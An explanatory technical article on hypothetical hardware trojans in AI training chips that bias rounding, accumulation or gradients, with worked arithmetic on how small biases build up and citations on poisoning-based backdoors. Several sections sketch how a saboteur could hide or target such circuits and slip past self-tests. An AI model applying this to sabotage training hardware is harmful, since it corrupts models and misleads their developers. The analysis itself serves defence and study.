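# Arithmetic trojans in AI training hardware: biased rounding, skewed sums and altered gradients

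## What does training ask of a chip's arithmetic, and what could a trojan change?

A hardware trojan is a malicious change hidden in a chip during design or manufacture. Security engineers have long worried about trojans in military electronics and in processors that handle secret data. Another possible target is the accelerators, such as GPUs, that companies use to train neural networks. These chips spend most of their time multiplying and adding numbers. A trojan in their arithmetic circuits could interfere with training without stealing data or shutting anything down, by returning sums and products that are always slightly too high or always slightly too low.

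Would errors like that slow the learning down, or teach the network something the attacker chose? Could anyone distinguish them from the numerical trouble that large training runs have anyway? Searches have found no documented case of such a trojan, so the evidence comes mostly from chips that broke by accident and from faults that researchers simulated. Understanding that evidence requires knowing what a chip calculates during training.

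### One training step

A neural network is a stack of layers, each with a matrix of adjustable numbers called weights. Training repeats the same cycle many thousands of times. In the forward pass, the network takes a batch of examples, and each layer multiplies its input by its weight matrix and applies a simple nonlinear function to every element of the result. A loss function reduces the final output to a single number that measures the error in the predictions. The backward pass works back from that number through the layers to calculate the gradient, which describes how a small change in each weight would affect the loss.

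On a large run, many chips do this at once, each on different examples, and then add up their gradients so that all of them apply the same correction. Training the largest Llama 3 model took 16,000 NVIDIA H100 GPUs, according to *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026), a study of simulated hardware faults in language-model training. The optimizer runs last. In its simplest form, it multiplies each weight's gradient by a small constant, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weight. The optimizers commonly used for language models also keep running averages of past gradients, so one wrong gradient affects several later updates.

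Most of the arithmetic in training is matrix multiplication. A layer with input X, weights W and output Y = XW needs three matrix products per training step. The forward pass computes XW. The backward pass uses G, the gradient of the loss with respect to Y, to compute GWᵀ, which goes back to the layer below, and XᵀG, which is the gradient for the weights. The operations that aren't matrix products include the nonlinear functions, the loss, the optimizer update and the summing of gradients across chips, which adds very long lists of numbers element by element.

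On an NVIDIA GPU this division is physical. Tensor Cores, an example of what the following sections call a matrix unit, compute the matrix products, and general-purpose cores do the rest. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) worked out how Tensor Cores calculate by feeding them carefully chosen numbers. Their paper, *Hawkeye*, reports that for some calculations Tensor Cores are at least ten times faster than general-purpose cores. A matrix unit works on small tiles, 16 by 16 in their tests. It multiplies a tile of A by a tile of B and adds the result to a running total C in a register called the accumulator, so that C becomes C + AB, then fetches the next pair of tiles. If a layer's input has 4,096 elements, each entry of the output is the sum of 4,096 products. At the end the chip usually rounds the total to a shorter format and writes it to memory.

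### Numbers with gaps between them

The tiles hold floating-point numbers, a binary version of scientific notation. One bit gives the sign, a few bits give an exponent (which power of two), and the rest give the fraction, the digits after an implicit leading 1. The exponent bits set how large or small a number can get, and the fraction bits set how finely the format divides the range between one power of two and the next.

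| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest value | Gap just above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.00000012 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 0.00098 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.0078 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 0.125 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 6 | 0.5 |

The last column is the ulp, or unit in the last place, which is the distance from one representable number to the next. It doubles at every power of two, so BF16 numbers just above 1 are 0.0078 apart and those just above 256 are 2 apart. A result that falls between two neighbours is rounded to one of them, and the standard rule picks the nearer. If a weight is 1 in BF16 and the optimizer adds 0.001, the result rounds back to 1 and the update is lost. For this reason, many training recipes keep a second copy of the weights in FP32 and apply the optimizer's updates to that copy.

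FP4 can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. In practice, each small block of FP4 numbers shares a scale factor that stretches or shrinks these values to fit the data. The survey *What is New in Stochastic Rounding* (2026) cites several projects that train language models this way. Using fewer bits reduces memory use and data traffic and allows smaller multipliers. But it also makes rounding coarser, so a circuit that rounds wrongly can do more damage.

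Rounding also means that the result of a floating-point sum can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Badash and colleagues give an FP16 example with the numbers 65504, −65504 and 1. Adding the first two gives 0, and adding 1 then gives 1. But if the sum starts with −65504 + 1, the exact result, −65503, rounds back to −65504 because FP16 numbers of that size are 32 apart. Adding 65504 then gives 0.

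Real chips disagree for the same kind of reason. Badash and colleagues multiplied two four-element vectors whose exact product is 0.002; an NVIDIA A100 returned 0.0020 and an NVIDIA L40S returned 0, though neither chip was broken. The IEEE 754 standard fixes the result of each individual operation, but a matrix unit adds many products, and its maker chooses the order of addition, the width of the intermediate sums and when to round. NVIDIA only partly documents these choices. The differences are systematic enough that Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, could build models that give different predictions on different types of GPU, without tampering with any chip.

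So the correct result of a long sum depends on who built the adder. This makes a trojan somewhat easier to hide, but less than it might seem, because a given matrix unit follows its own rules every time. Once Badash and colleagues had worked out the rules for Tensor Cores, they used an ordinary processor to reproduce the output to the last bit, on matrices as large as 4,096 by 4,096.

### Trigger, payload and place

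Descriptions of trojans usually separate the trigger, which is the condition that activates the trojan, from the payload, which is what the trojan then does. *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* (2026) distinguishes triggers that fire when certain internal signals coincide from those that wait for a sequence of events, often using a counter. Most trojans designed for stealth use a rare trigger, so that the chip behaves normally while its maker tests it. A triggered alteration acts only when a chosen condition occurs, while an always-on alteration has no trigger and affects every operation of the type it targets.

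An always-on trojan is a poor way to corrupt results on most chips. *Automatic Hardware Trojan Insertion using Machine Learning* (2022) notes that a trojan without a trigger must be limited to side effects, such as a change in temperature or current, to stay hidden. A processor that always adds wrongly fails its first test. Errors in the last bit may be a partial exception, because outsiders have no published answer to test against. This is an inference, and it depends on who did the tampering. A chip designer normally has a simulation that predicts every output bit, so if a factory altered the rounding, the finished chips would disagree with the simulation straight away. The chips and the simulation would agree if a rogue engineer or a supplier altered the design before anyone wrote the simulation, or altered both.

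Either kind of insider is possible in principle. In *Evil from Within*, Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2023) list as possible attackers the designer, an outside vendor of ready-made circuit blocks, someone who intercepts the design files on their way between companies, and the manufacturer. They think one rogue party is often enough. *ATTRITION* (2022) notes that trojans, unlike faulty software, cannot be removed with a patch, so the owner cannot repair the chip afterwards.

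Inside the training step, there are three places where one-sided errors could enter: rounding, accumulation and the values of the gradients.

A chip rounds whenever it moves a result into a shorter format. An altered circuit could favour one direction, such as always rounding down, without any information about what the numbers represent, and each error would be smaller than one ulp. Chips also accumulate sums inside the matrix unit and again when they add up their gradients. A trojan could drop low-order bits from the running total or change the order of the additions. When large terms cancel, the resulting error could be far larger than the last bit of the answer, as the 65504 example shows.

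Altering gradient values (shrinking them, flipping a sign, setting some to zero) is the most direct way to change the weights, but also the hardest to target, because a matrix unit receives tiles of numbers with no labels. Warnecke and colleagues faced this problem when they designed their own trojan, since an accelerator processes only excerpts of a model, without their context. To alter only gradients, a circuit would have to identify them by some external feature. It might use the number format, because some FP8 recipes store gradients with five exponent bits and everything else with four. It might also use location, because in the simplest form of parallel training, the circuits that add numbers across chips carry little except gradients. Both methods are conjectures with no published demonstration.

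### Why an error in training can outlast the chip

Using a finished network is called inference. It runs only the forward pass and leaves the weights unchanged, so an error spoils only the answer being computed. A permanently faulty chip will spoil more answers, but replacing it stops the errors. In training, an error can enter the weights, which are the product. The developer copies them onto other machines, and replacing the original chip does not correct them.

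How directly an error reaches the parameters depends on which matrix product it hits. Tyagi and colleagues separate errors in activations (the outputs of the layers), which they say the next calculation uses and then discards, from errors in weight gradients, which go straight into the parameters and make them drift. But a wrong activation can also reach the update indirectly, because the weight gradient is XᵀG, and X is an activation that the chip saved during the forward pass.

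Errors also spread from chip to chip. *How Meta Keeps Its AI Hardware Reliable* (Meta, 2025) reports that when an accidental fault produces a wrong gradient and raises no alarm, the chips in Meta's clusters exchange the corrupted values as true ones, and training across the whole cluster uses them. If an accident affects one of a thousand chips and the run averages their gradients, the error shrinks a thousandfold. A trojan in the design would cause errors on every chip, and if those errors all leaned the same way, averaging would not shrink them. This reasoning rests on arithmetic alone, and no one has tested it with a real trojan.

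Training could plausibly tolerate these alterations, because the process is already noisy, many recipes cap the size of the gradient, and later steps can correct earlier errors. Tyagi and colleagues accept this for occasional random faults but doubt that it holds for faults that recur step after step, as those from an always-on alteration would. Meta says that self-correction covers only a limited subset of cases.

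*ML Accelerator Reliability* (Deutsch, Ulitzsch and colleagues, 2025) reports a small experiment that trained AlexNet, an older image-recognition network, on a simulated accelerator with one bit in its weight logic stuck at zero. Training accuracy, measured with the fault present, showed no obvious change. Validation accuracy, measured without the fault, was severely degraded and kept getting worse as training went on, while a run with no fault reached about 79%. The paper's tentative explanation is that the network had adapted to the faulty circuit and did badly once the circuit worked properly.

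This example is limited evidence about trojans because it comes from a research talk that shows one fault with one random seed, and the fault imitates an accident. The stuck bit was number 28, which is part of the exponent in an ordinary 32-bit floating-point number, so the fault could change a weight by orders of magnitude. A rounding trojan would change the lowest bits instead.

### How much is on the public record

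Searches of preprints and the general web in late 2026 found no public case of a trojan in the arithmetic circuits of a training accelerator, and no published demonstration of one on real training hardware. The searches did not cover news archives, and they cannot rule out that such a chip exists. The trojans they did find act at inference, and include those in *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (Clements and Lao, 2018), *HAMLOCK* (2025) and *FINN-Tro* (2026). Researchers have also studied planting a backdoor during training by forcing errors in memory, but that attack works on chips without a trojan.

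*Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (Heidary and Joardar, 2026) is the closest to this subject in its choice of circuit. It simulates tampering with the adders inside an accelerator's multipliers by swapping input wires. Since A + B equals B + A, the results stay correct, and the chip passes its tests. But the swap puts more strain on a few chosen transistors, which age faster and eventually respond too late. After four simulated years, the accuracy of transformer models had fallen by 14% on average. The change has no trigger and adds virtually no circuitry, which suggests that an attack may need very little tampering. However, the experiments covered only inference, and errors from slow transistors are not the controlled, one-sided kind.

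General references mention the threat. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) says that trojans in GPUs or Google's TPUs could corrupt models or insert backdoors, but it doesn't describe a case. MITRE D3FEND, a public catalogue of attacks and defences, covers tampering with the AI hardware supply chain in a couple of sentences in its *Hardware* entry.

The gap has innocent explanations. Academic groups cannot make their own H100, the detailed designs are trade secrets, and an attacker who had succeeded would be unlikely to publish. Attackers may also have easier routes. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, divide attacks on a model into sabotage, which makes it less capable, and subversion, which plants behaviour that serves the attacker. For both, they expect the attacker to poison the training data, and they give other routes lower priority.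 They cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to put a backdoor into models of up to 13 billion parameters. Corrupting a chip design years in advance, for a model that does not exist yet, seems a much harder way to plant a behaviour. It is more plausible as a way to make a rival's training run a little worse without touching its data or code.

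## Why does one-sided rounding build up when random rounding cancels?

One rounding error in BF16 changes a number by less than one percent, and a training run contains so many roundings that no single one matters. Errors that are positive as often as negative mostly cancel, but a slight bias in one direction keeps adding up, even when it is far too small to make any individual result look wrong.

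### Three ways to round

Suppose an exact result lies a fraction f of the way from one representable number up to the next. Round-to-nearest rounds to the closer of the two. Truncation drops the extra digits, so a positive number always goes down, by f ulp. Stochastic rounding goes up with probability f and down with probability 1 − f, so its average error is f(1 − f) − (1 − f)f, which is zero for every f.

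The table gives the errors for positive numbers. The two middle columns assume that f is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the last column assumes that f is the same each time.

| Rounding | Average error | Spread (standard deviation) | Average error if f is always 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To nearest | 0 | 0.29 ulp | −0.2 ulp |
| Truncation | −0.5 ulp | 0.29 ulp | −0.2 ulp |
| Stochastic | 0 | 0.41 ulp | 0 |

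Stochastic rounding is noisier than round-to-nearest on any single result, and is better only when similar numbers recur. *What is New in Stochastic Rounding* gives the example of adding many copies of π, each rounded to four digits. Round-to-nearest turns every copy into 3.142, which is 0.00041 too high, so the total is off by 0.41 after 1,000 additions. Stochastic rounding returns 3.142 about 59% of the time and 3.141 otherwise, so the total is typically off by only about 0.016 after the same number of additions.

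Suppose each of N steps contributes an average error b plus an independent random part with spread s. The average errors add up to bN. The variances (squared spreads) of the random parts add up to Ns², so their combined spread is s√N. The bias overtakes the noise when bN = s√N, or N = (s/b)².

A circuit could produce a bias of b = 0.01 ulp per step by choosing the upper neighbour instead of the lower one in one rounding out of a hundred. Ordinary rounding has a spread of s = 0.29 ulp, so the bias overtakes the noise after about 840 steps. After 10,000 steps, the bias is 100 ulp and the noise is 29 ulp. After a million steps, the bias is 10,000 ulp and the noise is 290 ulp.

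### A weight that cannot move

The BF16 weight of 1.0 that loses an update of 0.001 is an example of the last column. The next BF16 number is 1.0078, so f is only 0.128 and the sum rounds back to 1.0. The same thing happens at every later step, so after 500 updates the weight is still 1.0 when it should be 1.5. Round-to-nearest has no bias on evenly spread numbers, but it is severely biased here because it rounds down every time.

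Stochastic rounding moves the weight up by 0.0078 with probability 0.128, an average increase of 0.001 per step. After 500 steps the weight is about 1.5, with a standard deviation of 0.06.

If a trojan raises the probability from 0.128 to 0.138, the extra drift is 0.01 × 0.0078, or 0.000078 per step, about 8% of the update. After 500 steps the weight averages 1.54 instead of 1.5, a shift smaller than the ordinary spread, so looking at one weight would not reveal it. But the drift stays the same size when the updates shrink. If the optimizer later takes steps of 0.0001, as it might near the end of a run, the same drift adds 78% to each of them.

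Ordinary rounding already has measurable effects of this kind. *Revisiting BFloat16 Training* (2020) identified the loss of small updates as the bottleneck when training entirely in 16 bits. One remedy was to round stochastically only in the subtraction that produces the new weight. The other was Kahan summation, which stores the part that rounding cuts off and adds it back later.

The problem has returned in reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which a language model generates answers and learns from their scores. *Closing the BF16-FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (2026) found that after the first four optimizer steps, 1.16% of the weights had changed in BF16 and 9.21% in FP16, which has gaps eight times smaller between representable numbers. BF16 also learned more slowly. Switching to stochastic rounding closed the gap in training reward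 on models of 1.5 to 30 billion parameters, though plain BF16 usually caught up later on two sets of competition mathematics problems. No fault or trojan was involved, and the harm was mainly slower training.

### How far a drift can go

So far nothing has opposed the drift. In training, the gradient does: as a weight moves away from its best value w\*, the loss gets steeper and the optimizer corrects more strongly. The simplest model is a quadratic loss, (λ/2)(w − w\*)², where λ is the curvature. With learning rate η and a drift b per step, the update is

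w ← w − ηλ(w − w\*) + b.

On average, the weight settles where the correction cancels the drift. That point is b/(ηλ) away from w\*, and the loss there is b²/(2η²λ) above its minimum.

With the drift of 0.000078 from the BF16 example, a learning rate η of 0.01 and a curvature λ of 1, the weight settles 0.0078 from its best value, which is one ulp. With a curvature of 0.01, it settles 0.78 away and the increase in loss is a hundred times larger. The harm is therefore greatest in flat directions, where the loss barely responds to the weight. These directions also take the longest to settle, roughly 1/(ηλ) steps, or 10,000 here. In a shorter run, the weight's distance from its best value would still be growing linearly when training ended.

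Lowering the learning rate η makes this kind of drift worse, because it weakens the correction but not the rounding error. If the bias is in the gradient instead, the optimizer multiplies the error β by η along with the rest of the gradient, so the resting point moves by β/λ whatever the learning rate.

The quadratic result agrees with a general theorem about stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest optimizer. In *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*, Ajalloeian and Stich (2020) treat the computed gradient as the true gradient ∇f plus zero-mean noise plus a bias. They assume that the squared size of the bias is at most m‖∇f‖² + ζ². The first term lets the bias grow with the true gradient, and the constant ζ² allows some bias even when the true gradient is zero.

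If ζ is zero and m is below 1, SGD with a suitable learning rate still converges, only more slowly. Otherwise the excess loss is only sure to fall to an error floor of

ζ²/(2μ(1 − m)) + ηLσ²/(2μ(1 − m)),

where σ² measures the noise, L is the largest curvature, and μ plays the part of the smallest. A smaller learning rate reduces the second term and leaves the first alone. With m = 0 the first term is ζ²/(2μ), exactly what the quadratic gives for a constant gradient error.

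Ajalloeian and Stich also added small constants to the gradient in a ten-dimensional test problem. A small constant raised the final error only when there was no noise, because noise otherwise determined how low the error could go. This toy problem suggests, but does not show, that a trojan's effect could be delayed. Noise would hide the bias for most of a run, and the effect would emerge when the developer lowers the learning rate at the end. The formula also assumes that the loss has a slope everywhere except at its minimum, which may not be true for a neural network. Without that assumption, a large constant bias can send the weight to infinity, as it does in one of the paper's examples.

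Whether a rounding trojan contributes to m or to ζ depends on how it rounds negative numbers. Suppose two training examples produce gradient elements of +1.003 and −1.003, which should cancel. Truncation to BF16 gives +1 and −1, which still cancel. A circuit that always rounds down gives +1 and −1.0078, which sum to −0.0078. Near a minimum, the gradient is the small remainder left after large opposing contributions mostly cancel, so always rounding down would leave a constant error there, while truncation would mostly scale the gradient by a factor slightly below 1.

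### What changes under Adam

Language-model training mostly uses Adam or its variant AdamW, which the theorem does not cover. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first average by the square root of the second before applying the learning rate.

This division removes some errors. If tampering makes every gradient of a weight 1% smaller, both averages shrink together and the update stays the same. But a constant error β in the gradient still causes drift. Where the true gradient averages zero with noise of spread σ, Adam moves the weight by about ηβ/√(β² + σ²) per step. If the noise is a hundred times larger than the error, the drift is 1% of a full step. If the noise is much smaller than the error, the drift is nearly a full step even when β is tiny, whereas SGD would move the weight by only ηβ. Adam and SGD still have the same resting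 point, where the true gradient and the error cancel. These results come from the update formula, not from an experiment.

The published result closest to this question is an analysis in *Stochastic Rounding for LLM Training* (2025). According to the summary in *What is New in Stochastic Rounding*, it shows that Adam can still converge despite the noise from stochastic rounding, particularly at larger learning rates. That noise averages to zero, so the result doesn't show that Adam can tolerate bias.

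### Where current recipes round

Keeping a 32-bit master copy of the weights almost eliminates drift from the first route, the rounding of the update itself. NVIDIA's report *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) gives enough detail to estimate what remains. It describes a 12-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens, or about 1.7 million steps at the batch size used. For most of the run, the learning rate was 0.00045 and the weight decay, a standard pull towards zero, was 0.1. Together they shrink each weight by 0.0045% per step, and in a completely flat direction nothing else opposes a drift. A drift of 0.01 ulp per step would therefore level off at 222 ulp. For a weight near 1, that is a shift of 0.000026 in the FP32 format NVIDIA used, compared with 1.7 in BF16.

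The matrix unit, however, multiplies with a low-precision copy, which the chip makes by rounding the master copy at each step. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) describes the consequence for reinforcement learning, where the model that generates the answers runs on a BF16 copy. Under round-to-nearest, the copy of a weight stays fixed while the master accumulates small updates, then jumps when the master passes the midpoint between two BF16 numbers. Under stochastic rounding, the copy switches between those two numbers in proportions that make its average equal to the master.

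Biased rounding at this point would not build up, because each new copy starts from the master. The copy would always be slightly off, and training could adapt to that. If the copies come out too low, the gradient pushes the master up until they fit. The model would then be slightly wrong on a chip that rounds properly. This is conjecture, but the network in the AlexNet experiment apparently adapted to the stuck bit in the same way.

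Activations and gradients have no such protection. An error in either enters the weight gradient XᵀG, and the master copy accumulates the result in FP32, which is precise enough to preserve a small bias. Suppose the rounding circuit adds the same small β to every element of G. The weight gradient then gains β times the sum of the layer's inputs. This sum would be small if positive and negative inputs balanced out, but many layers take their inputs from functions that never return a negative number, such as the squared ReLU in NVIDIA's model, so their inputs cannot cancel.

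Some recipes also drop the master copy. *Stochastic Rounding for LLM Training* stored the weights in BF16, rounded the updates stochastically, and reported better accuracy than the usual mix of BF16 and FP32 on models of up to 7 billion parameters. This saves memory, but every update then passes directly through the rounding circuit, so the example of the probability raised from 0.128 to 0.138 applies unchanged.

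### Four-bit training depends on unbiased rounding

FP4 values are so far apart that round-to-nearest distorts gradients by itself. A scaled gradient of 0.2 lies between 0 and 0.5, and round-to-nearest always returns 0. Stochastic rounding returns 0.5 in 40% of cases and 0 in the rest, so the average is 0.2.

NVIDIA's recipe rounds gradients stochastically, and rounds weights and activations to the nearest value. It also keeps about 15% of the linear layers in higher precision and scales the weights in square blocks. For the weight gradient, it mixes groups of 16 values before rounding them to reduce the effect of outliers. The finished model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, against 62.62% for the same model trained in FP8. Its loss stayed within 1% of the FP8 run's until the learning rate decreased, and was slightly more than 1.5% worse at the end of training.

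To test each ingredient, NVIDIA continued training the 12-billion-parameter model from 3.43 trillion tokens with that ingredient removed. Removing stochastic rounding made the loss worse, and NVIDIA calls it essential for convergence at this size. Unbiased rounding isn't better everywhere, though. A 1.2-billion-parameter model trained stably with stochastic rounding on the gradients but diverged with it on the weights or activations, possibly because of the extra noise. Stochastic rounding also isn't sufficient by itself. With every linear layer in FP4, training diverged early when everything was rounded to nearest, and adding only stochastic rounding did not ultimately prevent divergence.

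Other groups have reached similar designs. *What is New in Stochastic Rounding* describes several four-bit recipes that use stochastic rounding in the backward pass. *Quartet II* (2026) has the same goal, according to its subtitle, *Accurate LLM Pre-Training in NVFP4 by Improved Unbiased Gradient Estimation*.

In NVIDIA's recipe, only gradients get stochastic rounding, and NVIDIA's Blackwell chips have a separate mode for it in the instructions that convert numbers to FP4. This might let an attacker pick out the gradients among the unlabelled numbers. A trojan confined to that mode would affect the gradients and leave the forward pass untouched. Nobody has published an attack that uses this.

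### When the random rounding has a bias of its own

The best evidence on what a small rounding bias does to training comes from a design flaw. To round stochastically, a chip adds random bits to the digits it will drop and checks whether the sum carries into the digits it keeps. Generating random bits takes circuitry, so designers want to use few. Fitzgibbon and Felix (2025) showed in *On Stochastic Rounding with Few Random Bits* that the obvious way to round with few bits rounds towards zero too often. With N random bits, the average error is 2⁻⁽ᴺ⁺¹⁾ ulp if the input can take any value, and somewhat less if the input has few digits.

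The experiments simulated the rounding in software, using language models that stored their weights in an 8-bit format with no master copy. They used three random bits where four would have been exact. The bias formula gives an average of 1/32 ulp, or about 0.03 ulp, but the distortion of small updates is large. For a positive weight, an increase of 1/16 ulp should succeed one time in 16, and so should a decrease of the same size. With three random bits, the increase never succeeds and the decrease succeeds one time in eight.

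With the biased rounding, a small model's loss fell at first and then rose rapidly, while with round-to-nearest it just stopped improving. A model with 354 million parameters finished with a loss of 4.06, compared with 3.14 when the bias was corrected and 2.74 in an ordinary 16-bit run. Fitzgibbon and Felix caution that the result may not carry over to larger runs. Training without a master copy of the weights is also a harsh test. Still, an unintended bias of a few hundredths of an ulp did serious damage.

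The growth laws determine how many random bits a computation needs. El Arar, Fasi and colleagues (2024) proved in *Probabilistic error analysis of limited-precision stochastic rounding* that stochastic rounding with r random bits is biased, but that the bias disappears as r grows. For a sum of n terms, their results support an r of about half of log₂ n, which is 6 bits for 4,096 terms. This is because a bias of roughly 2⁻ʳ ulp overtakes the noise after roughly 4ʳ steps, or 4,096 steps when r is 6.

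Current chips use more bits than that. NVIDIA's Blackwell uses 16 random bits to round from FP32 to BF16, as many as the conversion drops, so the method has no bias in that conversion. But the interim report for a new IEEE standard on machine-learning arithmetic defines three variants of stochastic rounding with different amounts of bias and doesn't prescribe a number of random bits, so a saboteur inside a chip company could plausibly pass off a biased circuit as a design meant to save hardware.

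### The random bits become part of the arithmetic

Round-to-nearest has one correct output for each input, so a single wrong answer proves a fault. Stochastic rounding can correctly return either of the two neighbouring values, so the only thing that can be wrong is how often it returns each one. Anyone who relies on the result therefore has to trust the source of the random bits as well as the adder.

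On NVIDIA and AMD chips, the program supplies the random bits as an input to the rounding instruction, so anyone who recorded them can again predict the correct output. Graphcore's chips generate the bits themselves. A trojan could bias the rounding with a very small change to such a generator. If it held the sixth-highest random bit at 1, for instance, numbers would round up about 0.8 percentage points more often on average, close to the bias in the worked examples.

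In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2013) showed that a factory could tamper with a random-number generator almost invisibly. They used a design derived from the generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors and changed its dopants, the impurities that determine how each region of silicon conducts. Changing the dopants in four of the 32 transistors in a one-bit storage cell fixed the cell's output at 0 or 1, and they did this to selected cells. They added no transistors or wires, so microscope images of the wiring would look normal.

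The generator produces its output by encrypting one 128-bit internal value, using another as the key. Becker and colleagues froze the key and all but 32 bits of the first value. Anyone who knows the frozen bits can find an output in at most 2³² guesses instead of 2¹²⁸, yet the output passed the standard NIST suite of randomness tests. The altered generator would also pass its own self-test, which compares a 32-bit checksum, because an attacker can use simulation to find frozen values that give the right checksum, in about two billion tries on average.

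This trojan makes the bits predictable but keeps zeros and ones balanced, so stochastic rounding that used them would still average out correctly, and the attack would not bias a training run. A skewed generator is easier to catch. If a bit is 1 in 51% of cases instead of 50%, about 20,000 samples are enough to show it clearly, provided the tester can read the bits. The Intel case is still relevant because it shows that a factory can alter a generator without visibly changing the layout, and that a built-in self-test may not detect the change.

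Some designs have no random number generator. Patents from NVIDIA and Mellanox describe taking random-looking bits from the data, and a Huawei proposal uses the 14 lowest bits of the number being rounded, on the assumption that they are evenly distributed. The quality of the rounding then depends on the circuit that produced the number. If a trojan in the matrix unit cleared those low bits before the number arrived, there would never be a carry, so stochastic rounding would always truncate, with an average error of half an ulp.

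## How can the circuit that sums products skew the result?

Even matrix units that nobody has tampered with discard low-order bits. Each entry of a matrix product is a dot product, a long sum of products, and rounding after every addition would take a lot of circuitry, so the maker chooses where to simplify the rounding. NVIDIA's units truncate their long sums, and one generation of AMD's rounds part of the sum downwards. As far as anyone knows, none of the chips that researchers have measured contains a trojan, so any claim about trojans based on them is an inference.

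### From products to a total

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MMA-Sim*, worked out the procedure for ten GPU architectures. On most Tensor Core instructions it goes like this:

1. The unit multiplies each pair of inputs exactly and keeps every digit.
2. It finds the largest exponent among the products and the running total.
3. It shifts all the other numbers to the right until they line up with that exponent, and drops the bits that fall off the end.
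4. It adds the aligned numbers as if they were integers. This step is exact, so the order within a group makes no difference.
5. It normalizes the sum (shifts it so that a single 1 stands before the point), cuts it to the precision of the accumulator and stores it there.

Most of the error arises in step 3. When an H100 multiplies FP8 numbers with its native FP8 instruction, it keeps only 13 fraction bits after the shift. If the running total is 1,024, the last of those bits is worth 1,024/2¹³, or 0.125. If the chip then adds 32 products of 0.25 × 0.375 = 0.09375, the total should rise by 3. But each product is smaller than 0.125, so the shift discards it and the total stays at 1,024. Adding a thousand more such groups would not change it. With 16-bit inputs, the same chip keeps 25 fraction bits, so the last bit is worth about 0.00003 and the total rises by the full 3.

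Dropping bits before the addition also differs from rounding the exact sum towards zero. For example, 1 − 2⁻³⁰ rounded towards zero in FP32 is the largest FP32 number below 1. A Tensor Core drops the 2⁻³⁰ first and returns 1, which is slightly too high.

Some consequences look like faults. *Numerical behavior of NVIDIA tensor cores*, an earlier study of the V100, T4 and A100, found that such adders can be non-monotonic, meaning that raising an input can lower the output. Suppose the running total on a V100 is 1 − 2⁻²⁴ and the unit adds four products of 2⁻²⁴. The shift that aligns the products with the total keeps their bits, and the result is just above 1. If the total is exactly 1, its exponent is one higher, so the shift discards all four products and the result is 1.

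The sum can also depend on which factors produce a given product. Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, added two tiny products to 2.25 on a V100. The tiny products contributed to the result when the 2.25 came from 1.5 × 1.5, but were lost when it came from 1 × 2.25. The unit doesn't normalize products before aligning them, so 1.5 × 1.5 has a lower exponent than 1 × 2.25, which leaves room for one more low-order bit.

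### What truncation costs over a thousand additions

Suppose a circuit adds 1,000 positive terms to a running total that stays between two powers of two, so its ulp is a constant u. Truncation loses an average of u/2 per addition, or about 500u in all. Rounding to nearest leaves a random error of about 9u (0.29u × √1000).

In FP32, losing 500u from a total just above 1 reduces it by about 0.00006, which would noticeably affect few training runs. In an accumulator with 13 fraction bits, u is 1,024 times larger, so losing 500u removes about 6% of the total.

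Adding in chunks reduces the truncation loss because partial sums are smaller and have smaller ulps. If 1,024 similar positive terms are split into 32 chunks of 32, each partial sum is about 1/32 of the final total, so its ulp is about u/32, where u is the ulp of the final total. The 1,024 truncations at that size lose 16u, and adding up the 32 partial sums loses another 16u. The total loss is about 32u, compared with 512u for one long chain.

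The groups inside a Tensor Core don't give the same benefit, because the unit aligns every product with the running total before adding. Keeping extra bits during the addition does reduce the loss. An H100 keeps two beyond FP32's 23, so each product loses an eighth of an ulp on average instead of half.

### Differences between genuine chips

Badash and colleagues tested what a unit does with the bits it shifts out by giving it products of 1 and −1 and a third, tiny product. The 1 and −1 cancel, so the output is what remains of the third product after alignment. On an A100, a product of 1.5 × 2⁻²⁴ came out as 2⁻²⁴, and one of 2⁻²⁵ came out as 0 whether it was positive or negative, which shows that the A100 truncates these bits. They also found that the A100 adds the accumulator and the first eight products, then adds the other eight to that result, while Hopper GPUs such as the H100 add all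 sixteen at once.

Khattak and Mikaitis used tests like these to build software models of eleven NVIDIA GPUs, then corrected the models until they matched the hardware on large sets of random inputs. In *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026), Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani did the same for three generations of AMD GPUs. The first four columns of the table come from their results for FP16 inputs. The last two are estimates for the 1,000 positive terms above, assuming that each product is much smaller than the total and that its low digits are effectively random.

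| Chip | Products per group | Fraction bits kept | Final rounding | Average loss | Random spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA V100 | 4 | 23 | truncation | 500u | 9u |
| NVIDIA A100, L40S | 8 | 24 | truncation | 280u | 5u |
| NVIDIA H100, B200 | 16 | 25 | truncation | 150u | 3u |
| AMD MI100 | 4 | all | to nearest | 0 | 5u |
| AMD MI300X | 8 | 24, then 31 | to nearest | 0.25u | 3u |

Khattak and colleagues also used the software models to run a method that emulates high-precision matrix multiplication with several low-precision multiplications. With 16-bit inputs, the AMD models had similar errors, while the B200 model's error was consistently larger and grew with the length of the sum. They attribute this to the B200's truncation.

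An attacker could therefore produce a measurable bias by removing bits from the alignment. Each bit removed doubles the loss per product, and an H100 that kept 23 bits instead of 25 would have the same bias as a V100. That change would probably do little harm, because the V100 is a legitimate design from 2017 and people trained many networks on it. An attacker would need a much narrower alignment to do serious damage.

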